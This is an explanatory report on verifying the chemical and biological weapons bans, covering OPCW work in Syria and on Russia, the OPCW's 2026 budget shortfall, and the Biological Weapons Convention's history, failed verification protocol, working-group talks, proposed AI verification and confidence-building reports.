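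Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and was rushing to assign blame. That objection seems weak, because Syria's new government helped find the weapons and attributes them to the Assad government. But the new government has a political interest in blaming Assad, so independent analysis of the munitions and documents is still worthwhile.

In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had verified as destroyed since 2014. On 26 November Syria announced that it had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's (2026) report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. Katoub has nevertheless said he does not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

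Members rewarded Syria's cooperation before it had met their original conditions. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing the steps demanded in 2020, and as of late May 2026 it had completed none of them. But in November 2025 the conference had authorised the Executive Council to restore those rights based on progress, and specified that this set no precedent. The council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*.

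Punishing the individuals responsible has been harder. Assad fled to Russia. In June 2025, as part of normalising relations with Damascus, the United States lifted sanctions on scientists from his chemical weapons programme, a decision that Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep (2026) questioned in *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad’s Chemical Weapons Scientists?*

### Russia

Syria was a small, isolated country when members suspended it. Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council and once declared the world's largest chemical weapons stockpile. The OPCW verified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of it. Less than six months later, Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury.

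OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but the agency did not name a culprit. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. In August 2020 someone poisoned Alexei Navalny in Russia with another Novichok agent. He recovered in Germany, where OPCW experts took samples that confirmed the poisoning.

In October 2021, 45 members used the treaty's mildest procedure, the request for clarification, to put formal questions to Russia about Navalny's poisoning. Russia denied responsibility and sent back questions of its own, which met its duty to reply but clarified nothing. Fifty-five states issued a joint statement about the poisoning at that year's conference, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Russia has also denied the five European governments' later charge that it killed Navalny in prison with epibatidine.

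The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that is now in Schedule 3, on the battlefield in Ukraine, along with riot-control agents as a method of warfare. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts examined samples from the front and found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and soil. The OPCW did not say who had used it, because Ukraine had asked only for technical assistance and the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team works only on Syria. Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

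Members have had difficulty even criticising Russia collectively. The treaty's review conferences work by consensus, and in May 2023 Russia and its partners blocked a condemnation of violations, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington. Elections do not need consensus, and that November Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council for the first time since the treaty took effect. The defeat was embarrassing, but it was not a legal penalty, and Russia remained a member with a vote in the conference.

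Andrea Stricker (2025), a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, proposed giving Russia 90 days to demonstrate compliance or lose its voting rights, as happened to Syria. That would at least treat the two countries alike. But the suspension did not change Assad's behaviour, and there is little reason to think it would affect Russia more, since Russia depends far less on other governments' goodwill.

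### Did inspection fail the victims?

Stricker (2025) wrote that the norm against chemical weapons "hangs by a thread", and much of what happened in Syria supports that view. The people of Ltamenah waited three years for the OPCW to name their attacker, and nothing the agency did afterwards protected them. Events outside the treaty also caused both big changes in Syria's conduct. Assad gave up his declared weapons because he feared American bombs, and inspectors gained free access only after he lost the war.

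The treaty's designers left serious enforcement to the Security Council, where it broke down. This arrangement can work against a state without powerful allies. It could not work against Syria while Russia was willing to use its veto, and it is even less likely to work against Russia itself.

There is also a good case that the inspections helped. Assad could not use the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that left Syria in 2014, although nobody can know how many lives this saved. The discoveries of May 2026 directly confirmed that the secretariat had been right to keep refusing to accept his declaration. Its experts had not seen the hidden bombs, but they had concluded from gaps and contradictions in Syria's account that weapons were probably missing.

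The OPCW's teams could also start work about three months after Assad fell, because the organization already had trained inspectors, years of files and a legal mandate that did not depend on who ruled Syria. A new agency would have taken years to negotiate and staff, and more evidence would have disappeared in the meantime.

It is harder to assess whether the OPCW preserved the norm against chemical weapons. Syria and Russia both denied using them, and neither claimed a right to do so. This suggests that governments still think admitting it would hurt them. But denial is easy, and a ban does little for the people attacked if governments secretly break it while endorsing it in public. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that inspectors made the denials much less believable.

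Syria seems to show a failure of enforcement more than of inspection. The OPCW detected violations and eventually identified several of the perpetrators, even though the Syrian government obstructed its investigations, but it never had the power to protect anyone. For a treaty to stop violations as well as expose them, governments would have to agree in advance on penalties that the violator's allies cannot veto, which they did not do for chemical weapons.

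### The budget crisis of 2026

The agency is useful mainly because it is still there when politics changes, so it has to survive until then. In late 2026 its survival came into doubt, for a reason that had little to do with Syria or Russia.

On 23 November the new Director-General, Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its 83 million euro annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to the United States not paying its 2026 dues in full. The Russian state outlet Sputnik put the total unpaid at about 20 million euros, in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026).

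The OPCW is vulnerable because its members pay according to a scale based on that of the United Nations, which places much of the burden on a few countries. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) gives these amounts:

| Member | Share of dues | Amount for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | €17.6 million |
| China | 20.2% | €16.2 million |
| Japan | 7.0% | €5.6 million |
| Germany | 5.8% | €4.6 million |
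| Russia | 2.1% | €1.7 million |
| All 193 members | 100% | €80.0 million |

The United States and China together owe 42% of total dues. The gap of 20 million euros is 2.4 million more than the United States' full dues for 2026, so other members must have owed at least that much between them. But the American share is the largest, and no group of small countries could easily replace it.

The OPCW has little leverage over a member that does not pay. Under the treaty, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. A large contributor can therefore cause a crisis well before it faces any penalty. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department itself had described the agencies affected by the American restrictions as advancing US national security.

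Dallafior ordered every branch of the secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December so that managers could assess the finances and revise their plans for 2027. The newspaper Kommersant reported in *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) that operations might stop on 1 January. The two dates probably refer to a short pause in December and a longer halt in the new year if the money does not arrive. As of 5 December, there appeared to be no public report that the United States had paid its arrears or that the OPCW had resumed normal operations.

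Deutsch reported that the pause might also interrupt the destruction of munitions in Syria. That work has a separate fund of voluntary contributions, but in May the OPCW estimated that it needed another million euros for Syria in 2026 and 12.5 million for 2027. A delay could be dangerous, since experts have warned that more weapons may still be buried or vulnerable to theft, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

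## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspections?

The biological treaty has no inspectorate like the OPCW's because the governments that wrote it decided in 1971 that they could do without one. Diplomats spent much of the 1990s designing a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Talks on verification resumed in 2023. By early December 2026 they had produced most of a draft plan for further talks, but no inspections.

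### How checks dropped out of the treaty

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited American research to defence, such as work on vaccines. He asked for nothing in return, and three months later he gave up toxins as well.

Nixon's advisers had practical reasons for giving up biological weapons. Germs usually take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials feared that poorer countries would learn from further American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But biological weapons could still be effective, as American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could spread germs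 over a very large area.

Britain had presented a draft treaty in Geneva four months before Nixon spoke. British officials thought inspectors could not verify a ban on production, since so many laboratories and factories grow microbes for ordinary reasons. They proposed investigating complaints instead. A state that suspected a germ attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and no government could veto the investigation. Complaints about secret production would go to the Security Council.

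The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. In 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty, but only if the provisions for investigation were dropped. Britain and the United States agreed because they wanted the Soviet Union in the treaty.

The United States and Britain probably thought they were giving up little by agreeing to a treaty without inspections. Both had already renounced biological weapons, so a ban on everyone else could only help them, and they seem to have assumed that Soviet generals would see as little use for these weapons as their own generals did.

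### Consulting and complaining

The treaty has two articles that serve in place of inspections. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem, either directly or through the United Nations. At their five-yearly review conferences, members later agreed that any one of them could call a formal meeting of all the others. An accused government must take part in consultations but does not have to let anyone into a building.

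Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council and should attach all the evidence it has. Members must cooperate with any investigation the council starts, but it has never started one.

Members have held the formal consultative meeting only twice. Cuba called the first in 1997, after accusing an American aircraft of dropping crop-eating insects on the island. The officials in charge reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion. Russia called the second in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. When members failed to agree, Russia made the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to investigate. Its proposal needed nine votes and received two, from Russia and China. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) counts this episode among the events that led members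 to take up verification again.

Few governments found Russia's charges against the United States and Ukraine convincing, but the procedure could neither prove nor disprove them. The treaty has no impartial inspectors whom an innocent government could invite in to clear its name.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, and it broke the treaty on a huge scale. In 1973–74, after signing but before the treaty took effect, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat. Officially it was a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and its institutes and factories did make medicines, but many of its scientists worked on turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. It employed tens of thousands of people.

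The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological work for hostile purposes but permits ordinary biology, and each building in the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat had a plausible peaceful explanation. Some plants made little or no weapons material in peacetime but stood ready to produce large amounts if war came, so a visitor might have found no stockpile.

The Soviet military ran its own laboratories alongside Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from one of them in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Article V gave the Americans no right to visit, so Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Researchers then showed that most of the victims had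 been downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

The outside world learned about Biopreparat from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 he let a joint team visit four sites. The hosts kept the team away from some rooms and equipment and denied everything, but the visitors saw enough to be convinced that Pasechnik was right. In 1992 Biopreparat's deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States and described the programme in far more detail. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit one another's facilities. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and the foreign teams never got into the Russian military's laboratories.

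The visits of 1991 offer some evidence that inspections would have caught Biopreparat early, since experienced visitors to a plant noticed things that didn't fit its cover story. But they went there because a defector had told them where to look and what to look for. Inspectors without that help might have accepted the explanations they heard.

### The attempt at repair, 1991–2001

A technical study, a negotiation and a refusal took place over the following decade. They are easy to confuse, partly because the study and the negotiation were both conducted in bodies officially called an "Ad Hoc Group".

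The treaty's members set up the study, usually known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), in 1991 to give a scientific judgement on which measures might work, not to write a treaty. Its experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite images, surveys of scientific papers, interviews, sampling and permanent monitors inside plants. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could usefully increase confidence.

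A special conference in September 1994 created what is now called the Ad Hoc Group, which all members could join. Its cautious mandate, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), was to consider measures, "including possible verification measures", and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument "as appropriate". In July 1997, the group began to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement to the treaty. Its March 1997 draft on declarations (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) gives an idea of how far apart governments were. Square brackets, which mark disputed text, surround the deadline, the future organisation that would receive the declarations, and even the word "verification".

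In April 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, governments would have had to declare the biodefence and biotechnology facilities most easily diverted to weapons. They could have questioned one another about doubtful declarations, which might have led to a visit. Inspectors would also have made "transparency visits" to declared facilities chosen at random. The host government would have controlled what the inspectors saw, making these visits much less intrusive than an OPCW inspection. The text also provided for investigations of suspicious sites and suspected attacks.

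On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets to foreign visitors. Parts of the drug industry supported the second objection.

The group worked by consensus, so it broke up the next month without a protocol. That December the United States proposed ending its mandate, other members refused, and the treaty's review conference ended in disarray. The Ad Hoc Group still exists in law, and diplomats remain careful about this. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) specifies that nothing in its proposals replaces or changes the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate.

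Littlewood and Lentzos report that China, Iran and Russia still treat the American decision as the main cause of the treaty's weakness. The decision was certainly the immediate cause of the protocol's failure, but several other governments disliked parts of Tóth's text and could let the United States take the blame. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted the protocol if the United States had.

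### Can inspectors verify a ban on germs?

The American argument of 2001 rested on technical doubts about whether the treaty could be verified, which many specialists still share. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible. James Revill, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is more hopeful. His article *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024), first published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, goes through the difficulties and suggests ways around some of them.

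The most basic difficulty is quantity. An OPCW inspector can add up how much thiodiglycol a plant made and ask where it went, but the same sum means little for microbes because they reproduce. With enough nutrients, bacteria that divide every 30 minutes multiply 1,024-fold in five hours, which turns one gram into about a kilogram. A laboratory could stay below any legal limit until the day it wanted to exceed it, and could destroy a suspicious stock just as quickly.

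Russia wants lists of pathogens and quantitative limits. Littlewood and Lentzos reply that accounting for materials "will not work" under this treaty, and NTI (2022), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls a full accounting system technologically and practically infeasible. Revill thinks members might agree on a list of agents to decide which facilities must report, as the chemical treaty does with its schedules. Such a list would take a long time to negotiate and would miss new agents. He sees much less value in thresholds.

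Accounting did help in one case. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq learned that the country had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could have used. The discrepancy helped force Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. So inspectors may be able to count what goes into a large programme even when they can't usefully count the germs. But the inspectors in Iraq had extraordinary powers because the country had just lost a war, and a small programme would need far less medium.

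Another problem is that weapons work can use ordinary equipment. The steel tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and Fluegel notes that an observer cannot immediately tell the two kinds of work apart. Inspectors would also have many places to check. Revill counts about 17,000 institutions that published biology papers in 2022. At the OPCW's pre-pandemic rate of 241 facility inspections a year, visiting each institution once would take about 70 years.

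This figure overstates the difficulty, because no inspectorate, including the OPCW's, visits every facility. A biological inspectorate could begin with the few dozen laboratories worldwide with the highest level of containment, along with large fermentation plants and declared biodefence sites. Inspectors could also judge whether a facility as a whole fits its stated purpose. A vaccine plant with no customers, or with equipment for producing fine airborne particles, would need explaining. Such judgements are weaker evidence than a failed mass balance, and they depend heavily on the inspectors' experience.

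Biodefence is probably the hardest of the three problems. To prepare a defence, scientists may need to handle dangerous pathogens and study how an attacker would spread them, which looks much like preparing an attack. An inspection could also show foreigners which diseases a country's vaccines do not cover. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government described both projects as defensive, but other governments would have had reason to want inspections, just as it had reason not to want them.

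The chemical treaty handles such conflicts through managed access. Negotiators could adapt this by letting inspectors confirm a laboratory's general purpose while letting the laboratory hide its results. That would protect many secrets, but it would not help much when the secret is the purpose of the experiment.

Revill's broader reply to critics is that no affordable and politically acceptable system could guarantee detection of every weapon, but several measures together could give governments considerably more confidence than they have now. He recommends trial inspections, which helped the negotiators of the chemical treaty, and a new technical study modeled on VEREX. Experts could consider tools that barely existed in 2001, such as using genetic evidence to trace a microbe's origin.

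The technical objections to inspections seem strong against a copy of the chemical treaty, with thresholds and routine checks of quantities, but weaker against investigations of particular suspicions. A team sent to Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have examined patients, interviewed doctors and mapped the deaths without having to count microbes. Scientists eventually identified the source partly in this way. The UN Secretary-General can now investigate suspected use of biological weapons, under a procedure that governments agreed in the 1980s. Nobody has equivalent authority to investigate suspected production, mostly for political reasons.

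### A treaty with four staff

Any inspectorate would have to start almost from nothing. The treaty's Implementation Support Unit began with three posts and now has a fourth, which is temporary and ends in 2027. The unit handles members' yearly reports, organises meetings and encourages more countries to join.

Revill puts the treaty's budget for 2023 at $2.1 million. The OPCW spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections in 2022, and the International Atomic Energy Agency allocated more than $166 million to nuclear verification. The working group's 2025 draft would make the unit's fourth post permanent and add three more, for a total of seven. The new staff would mainly support scientific reviews and international assistance, so even the larger unit could not carry out inspections.

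### The working group since 2022

At their review conference in December 2022, members agreed to discuss verification again. They set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, with seven subjects to cover and 60 days of meetings over four years. Ten of those days were for compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

At the half-way point, in December 2024, Littlewood and Lentzos saw three camps. China, Iran and Russia wanted a single binding agreement close to the protocol of the 1990s. The United States, Britain and the European Union opposed making that the only route and preferred to improve the treaty piece by piece. A large and varied group, including Norway, Singapore, Malawi and Panama, was willing to consider either approach, and many of its members favoured a binding agreement in the end.

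The American position had moved further than this division suggests. The United States had proposed making some of the voluntary yearly reports legally mandatory. In November 2024, it and six allies published a paper outlining an organisation that could make "familiarization visits" to maximum-containment laboratories. Littlewood and Lentzos called the paper more concrete than anything members had put forward in over two decades. The visits would fall far short of inspections, but they would let foreign officials into the laboratories.

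Progress since then has been slow. The session of December 2024 ended abruptly. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, gave a speech that CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) described as the most furious its writer had seen in international diplomacy. A year later the group again failed to adopt a report, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed. Members added more sessions in 2026.

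The draft that governments have been negotiating would create another working group, not inspections. The group would study declarations, visits, investigations and the possibility of a permanent agency, and would normally report to the review conference after next. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts that conference in 2032. Even if every government accepts the draft, inspectors are unlikely to visit a laboratory under this treaty before the 2030s.

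In August 2026 the group settled part of the argument over what its successor should discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise that follows the wording of the treaty's first article. The new group would consider banned activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", then equipment and means of delivery. Russia can read this wording as an opening for numerical limits, though Western governments have not promised any. Delegates found it harder to agree on whether new measures could be legally binding, and the United States raised doubts about the legally binding language.

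### The American proposal for AI verification

In the middle of these talks, the United States appeared to reverse its 2001 position. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

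Little followed from the proposal. Zanders reports in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the United States submitted no paper on it to the working group's December session. At a lunchtime event the United States held on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said AI might help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research or screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he ended his speech by calling for new thinking on verification without mentioning AI. According to UNODA, the United States and Germany planned to use a further event in August 2026 to again discuss practical near-term uses, leaving more ambitious ones until models and data improved.

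AI could plausibly help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images on a scale that four officials in Geneva could not manage. But it cannot give inspectors the legal right to enter a laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that the technology cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to. Biopreparat's managers controlled both what the Soviet Union declared and what most of their scientists published, so an AI system that relied on those two sources would have started with the managers' cover story.

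Fluegel suggests that diplomats treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. That is sensible, since American opposition had been the largest obstacle for 24 years. But by August 2026, American delegates were questioning references to legally binding measures, so the opening now looks narrower.

### The session of December 2026

The working group opened its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

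By the end of August, the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, but agreement on each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole. The remaining text also included some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions.

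Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. CBW Events thought that many governments would then refuse to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates had already begun to ask whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. Members could use the Protocol to improve investigations of suspected attacks, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would give them no way to look for secret weapons programmes like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

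## What did confidence-building measures add to the biological treaty?

The Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures are reports that some members have sent the others each year since 1987, covering their laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. Compiling the reports has taught many governments about their own laboratories, and the reports give other members something to ask questions about. But nobody has the job of checking them, and the Soviet Union sent one every year while its Biopreparat organization was working on biological weapons. Few of the officials responsible for the reports regularly read those from other countries.

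### Why governments agreed to report

By 1986 the treaty had been in force for eleven years, but its members still had no regular way of learning what went on in one another's laboratories. The United States was disputing the Soviet explanation of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. At a review conference that September, members agreed to exchange information each year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), experts from 39 countries met in Geneva the next spring to write the reporting forms, and the first reports were due in October 1987.

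A review conference could set up the exchange quickly, by consensus and without amending the treaty, but this left the legal standing of the reports unclear. The conference declared that members "are to implement" the measures, and governments still disagree about whether that obliges them to report. Some argue that it does, because members agreed to the reports in the same way as they agree to their yearly financial contributions. Others reply that reporting is voluntary because the treaty never mentions the reports. A government that sends nothing faces no penalty under either reading.

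In the first four years, between 17 and 29 countries reported each year. In 1991 the next review conference tried to raise that number by adding a cover sheet on which a government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". It also added national biodefence programmes, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants to the subjects covered. The official reason was to strengthen the exchange of information. Foreign experts had also visited Biopreparat that January and UN inspectors had begun work in Iraq, which had probably shown how much the first forms left out.

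### What each form covers

The conferences recorded only a general aim, so the suspicion behind each form is partly a matter of inference.

In the first part of Form A, governments list centres that meet very high safety standards or specialise in permitted work directly related to the treaty, and describe each centre's work in general terms. A neighbouring country is less alarmed by a high-security laboratory it has already read about than by one it discovers in a satellite image. The second part covers biodefence programmes, which other governments may worry are cover for preparing an attack.

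Governments use Form B to report outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern of a disease, for example in their place or timing. They give the type of disease, the approximate area and the number of cases. A prompt report of this kind on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk would have given outside scientists some facts to test, though it would not have proved that the outbreak was natural.

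Form C encourages scientists to publish their research, on the theory that people who publish openly are less likely to be working on something secret. Form D, which covered contacts between scientists in different countries, had a similar purpose, but members dropped it in 2011.

Form E, which lists laws and regulations, addresses the fear that a country might do nothing to stop a terrorist group or a company from making weapons on its territory. Form F covers past offensive and defensive programmes, because a state that once made biological weapons may still have the people and equipment to make them again. A full account of the old programme would help others judge whether it had closed.

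Form G lists factories that make vaccines for people, because the same tanks could grow germs for a weapon. Russia wants the form to include animal vaccines, and Britain has said it could support expanding the form.

The forms have barely changed since 1991, partly because any change needs consensus. Russia has proposed a new section on military biological work that a country carries out abroad, and in August 2026 it was still pressing members to consider the idea. Western governments have reason to see the proposal as an extension of Russia's accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine.

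### Who sends reports

Participation has grown a good deal, though not steadily. The figures up to 2021 come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's history, and those for 2023 and 2024 from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The 2025 figure comes from the Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

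| Year | Countries reporting |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1991 | 43 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2003 | 35 |
| 2006 | 58 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025 (to 12 September) | 108 |

The share of the treaty's members that reported passed half for the first time in 2021 and was about 60% in 2024. In September 2025 the support unit expected another record.

Practical help seems to explain much of the recent growth in reporting. Before 2006, UN officials had no explicit authority to remind a government that its report was late. The support unit now sends a reminder three months before the 15 April deadline. It also ran 55 training events between 2022 and August 2025, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of a debate among members. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.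 Bhutan's delegate said that the main obstacle for many small countries was a lack of technical capacity rather than political will. Donors pay for most of the training, and the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, warned that the gains could be reversed if donors stopped paying.

The totals are a poor measure of how complete the reports are. A cover sheet with every "nothing to declare" box ticked counts as a report, as does a single form submitted under the "step-by-step" approach, which Japan has promoted as a way for newcomers to start with whatever information they have. The support unit publishes no measure of completeness because it has no mandate to analyse the reports' contents.

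### Who reads them

Any member can read every report, but the public can read only those that governments choose to release. As of August 2025, governments had restricted 65% of that year's reports to other members. Some may have ticked the box for restriction years ago and not reconsidered it since. Restriction matters because no official body studies the reports, and the university researchers and campaign groups who would naturally do so can't read the restricted ones.

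For the first two decades, the reports were also physically hard to read. The UN bound them, untranslated and in six languages, into a single document that was typically more than 1,000 pages long, and sent it to diplomats in New York and Geneva. Readers can now search and machine-translate the reports on an online platform that opened in March 2024.

Better access has not necessarily produced many readers. Late in 2024 the support unit polled about 60 officials at a workshop for national contact points, who are usually responsible for their country's report. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 34% did so sometimes, 30% hardly ever and 29% never. The sample was small and not strictly representative, and intelligence analysts who don't attend workshops in Geneva may read the reports closely. Still, the officials polled know the system better than almost anyone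 else in their governments, and more than half of them rarely or never looked at other countries' reports.

### The 2024 interview study

The most detailed evidence on why the system works as it does comes from *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), a Johns Hopkins University study. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Thirty-eight worked on or with national delegations, and 15 were independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks, then sorted the responses under 73 thematic codes. They focused on themes raised in at least ten interviews but also kept some they had judged important in advance.

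Many interviewees described a vicious circle. Governments doubt that the reports are worth the effort, partly because so many countries do not take part and nobody analyses the results. They therefore put little effort into their own reports, which makes the collection less useful. The first report is by far the hardest, because an official has to find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant work. In later years, most of the job is updating the previous report.

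Interviewees distinguished deliberate omissions from honest confusion when discussing the quality of the reports. Some said governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. But countries also understand "biodefence" differently, and an official with no staff may miss a laboratory. There is no routine way to find out whether an omission was deliberate. A few delegations said they had followed up privately with other governments, but this appeared to be rare. Several people wanted a friendly way to ask questions, less formal than the treaty's consultation procedure.

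Interviewees also thought parts of the forms were out of date. Form A focuses on the most secure laboratories, yet scientists do a lot of work with dangerous pathogens at lower safety levels. Outbreak news and scientific papers now appear online long before the annual report. Several interviewees would prefer countries to describe their research programmes rather than list publications, and to explain how their laws work rather than list the titles. They also warned that longer forms might put countries off reporting at all.

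Governments also valued the reporting for their own purposes, which was less expected. Delegations said that gathering the information helped them understand their country's research, meet the people who ran it and notice gaps in the law. Poorer countries also used the reports to find partners for scientific cooperation.

The people who agreed to be interviewed for the study probably cared more about the reports than those who did not. The researchers had invited more than 160 people and offices, and 11 governments declined outright. Interviews also cannot establish whether certain countries' reports are false, only that experts distrust them.

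### What the Soviet reports left out

The Soviet Union, and then Russia, sent a report every year from 1987 to 2021. Only eight other countries did the same, among them the United States, Britain and Germany. In August 2025 Russia's delegate told the working group that the country had taken part every year since 1987 and had volunteered more information than the forms required.

Biopreparat was still operating for the first few of those years. The Soviet reports cannot have disclosed its purpose, because Soviet officials were still denying it in 1991. A government did not need an elaborate lie to hide such work on the early forms. It could correctly give an institute's name and address, describe its vaccine research and leave out the rest.

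The reports therefore can't do much against a government that is determined to deceive, and submitting one every year is no evidence of honesty. Pasechnik's defection exposed Biopreparat, and the annual reports seem to have played little part. They may play a similarly small part today. In 2024, satellite images raised international concern by showing a major expansion of Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian laboratory with historical links to biological weapons, though the images cannot show what the new buildings are for.

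A false report can still be useful once other evidence turns up, because it puts a government's account on record and investigators can look for contradictions. The OPCW's specialists did this with Syria's declaration, but checking it was their job, and Syria had a legal duty to make it complete. Under the biological treaty, another government would have to notice a discrepancy and decide that raising it was worth a diplomatic quarrel.

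### Going further without verification

Several governments have proposed voluntary steps beyond the reports, such as peer review, in which a country invites foreign experts to examine how it carries out the treaty. The experts might study its laws or visit a laboratory. Germany spoke in favour of both kinds of review in August 2025, Switzerland said such voluntary exercises had proved their value, and Argentina has explored a regional version through the Organization of American States.

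Peer review lets visitors question the people who do the work, which they can't do by reading a form. But the host decides whether to invite anyone, and presumably which building to show them. A country with a secret programme could hold an exemplary peer review at a different site. Peer review is therefore most useful to a government that has nothing to hide and wants to answer an unfair accusation, or to one that wants advice on its safety rules.

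The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses the term "enhanced transparency" for a wider set of measures between the present reports and traditional verification. In NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development*, the aims are to reduce misunderstandings about research and make a real weapons programme harder to hide. Its six proposals are to:

- define the kinds of weapons programme that the measures should detect;
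- test whether public data and AI analysis can reveal signs of one;
- run a pilot project in which visitors to a site collect samples and data while protecting companies' secrets;
- modernise the existing reports;
- create a joint process in which members demonstrate and assess compliance;
- strengthen the support unit as a step towards a permanent organisation.

Some of these proposals are modest, but a standard process for assessing compliance, combined with samples from site visits, would be close to verification, except that countries would have no legal duty to take part. Governments that dislike inspections may object for that reason. However, a few willing countries could try the sampling and visits without waiting for all 189 members to agree.

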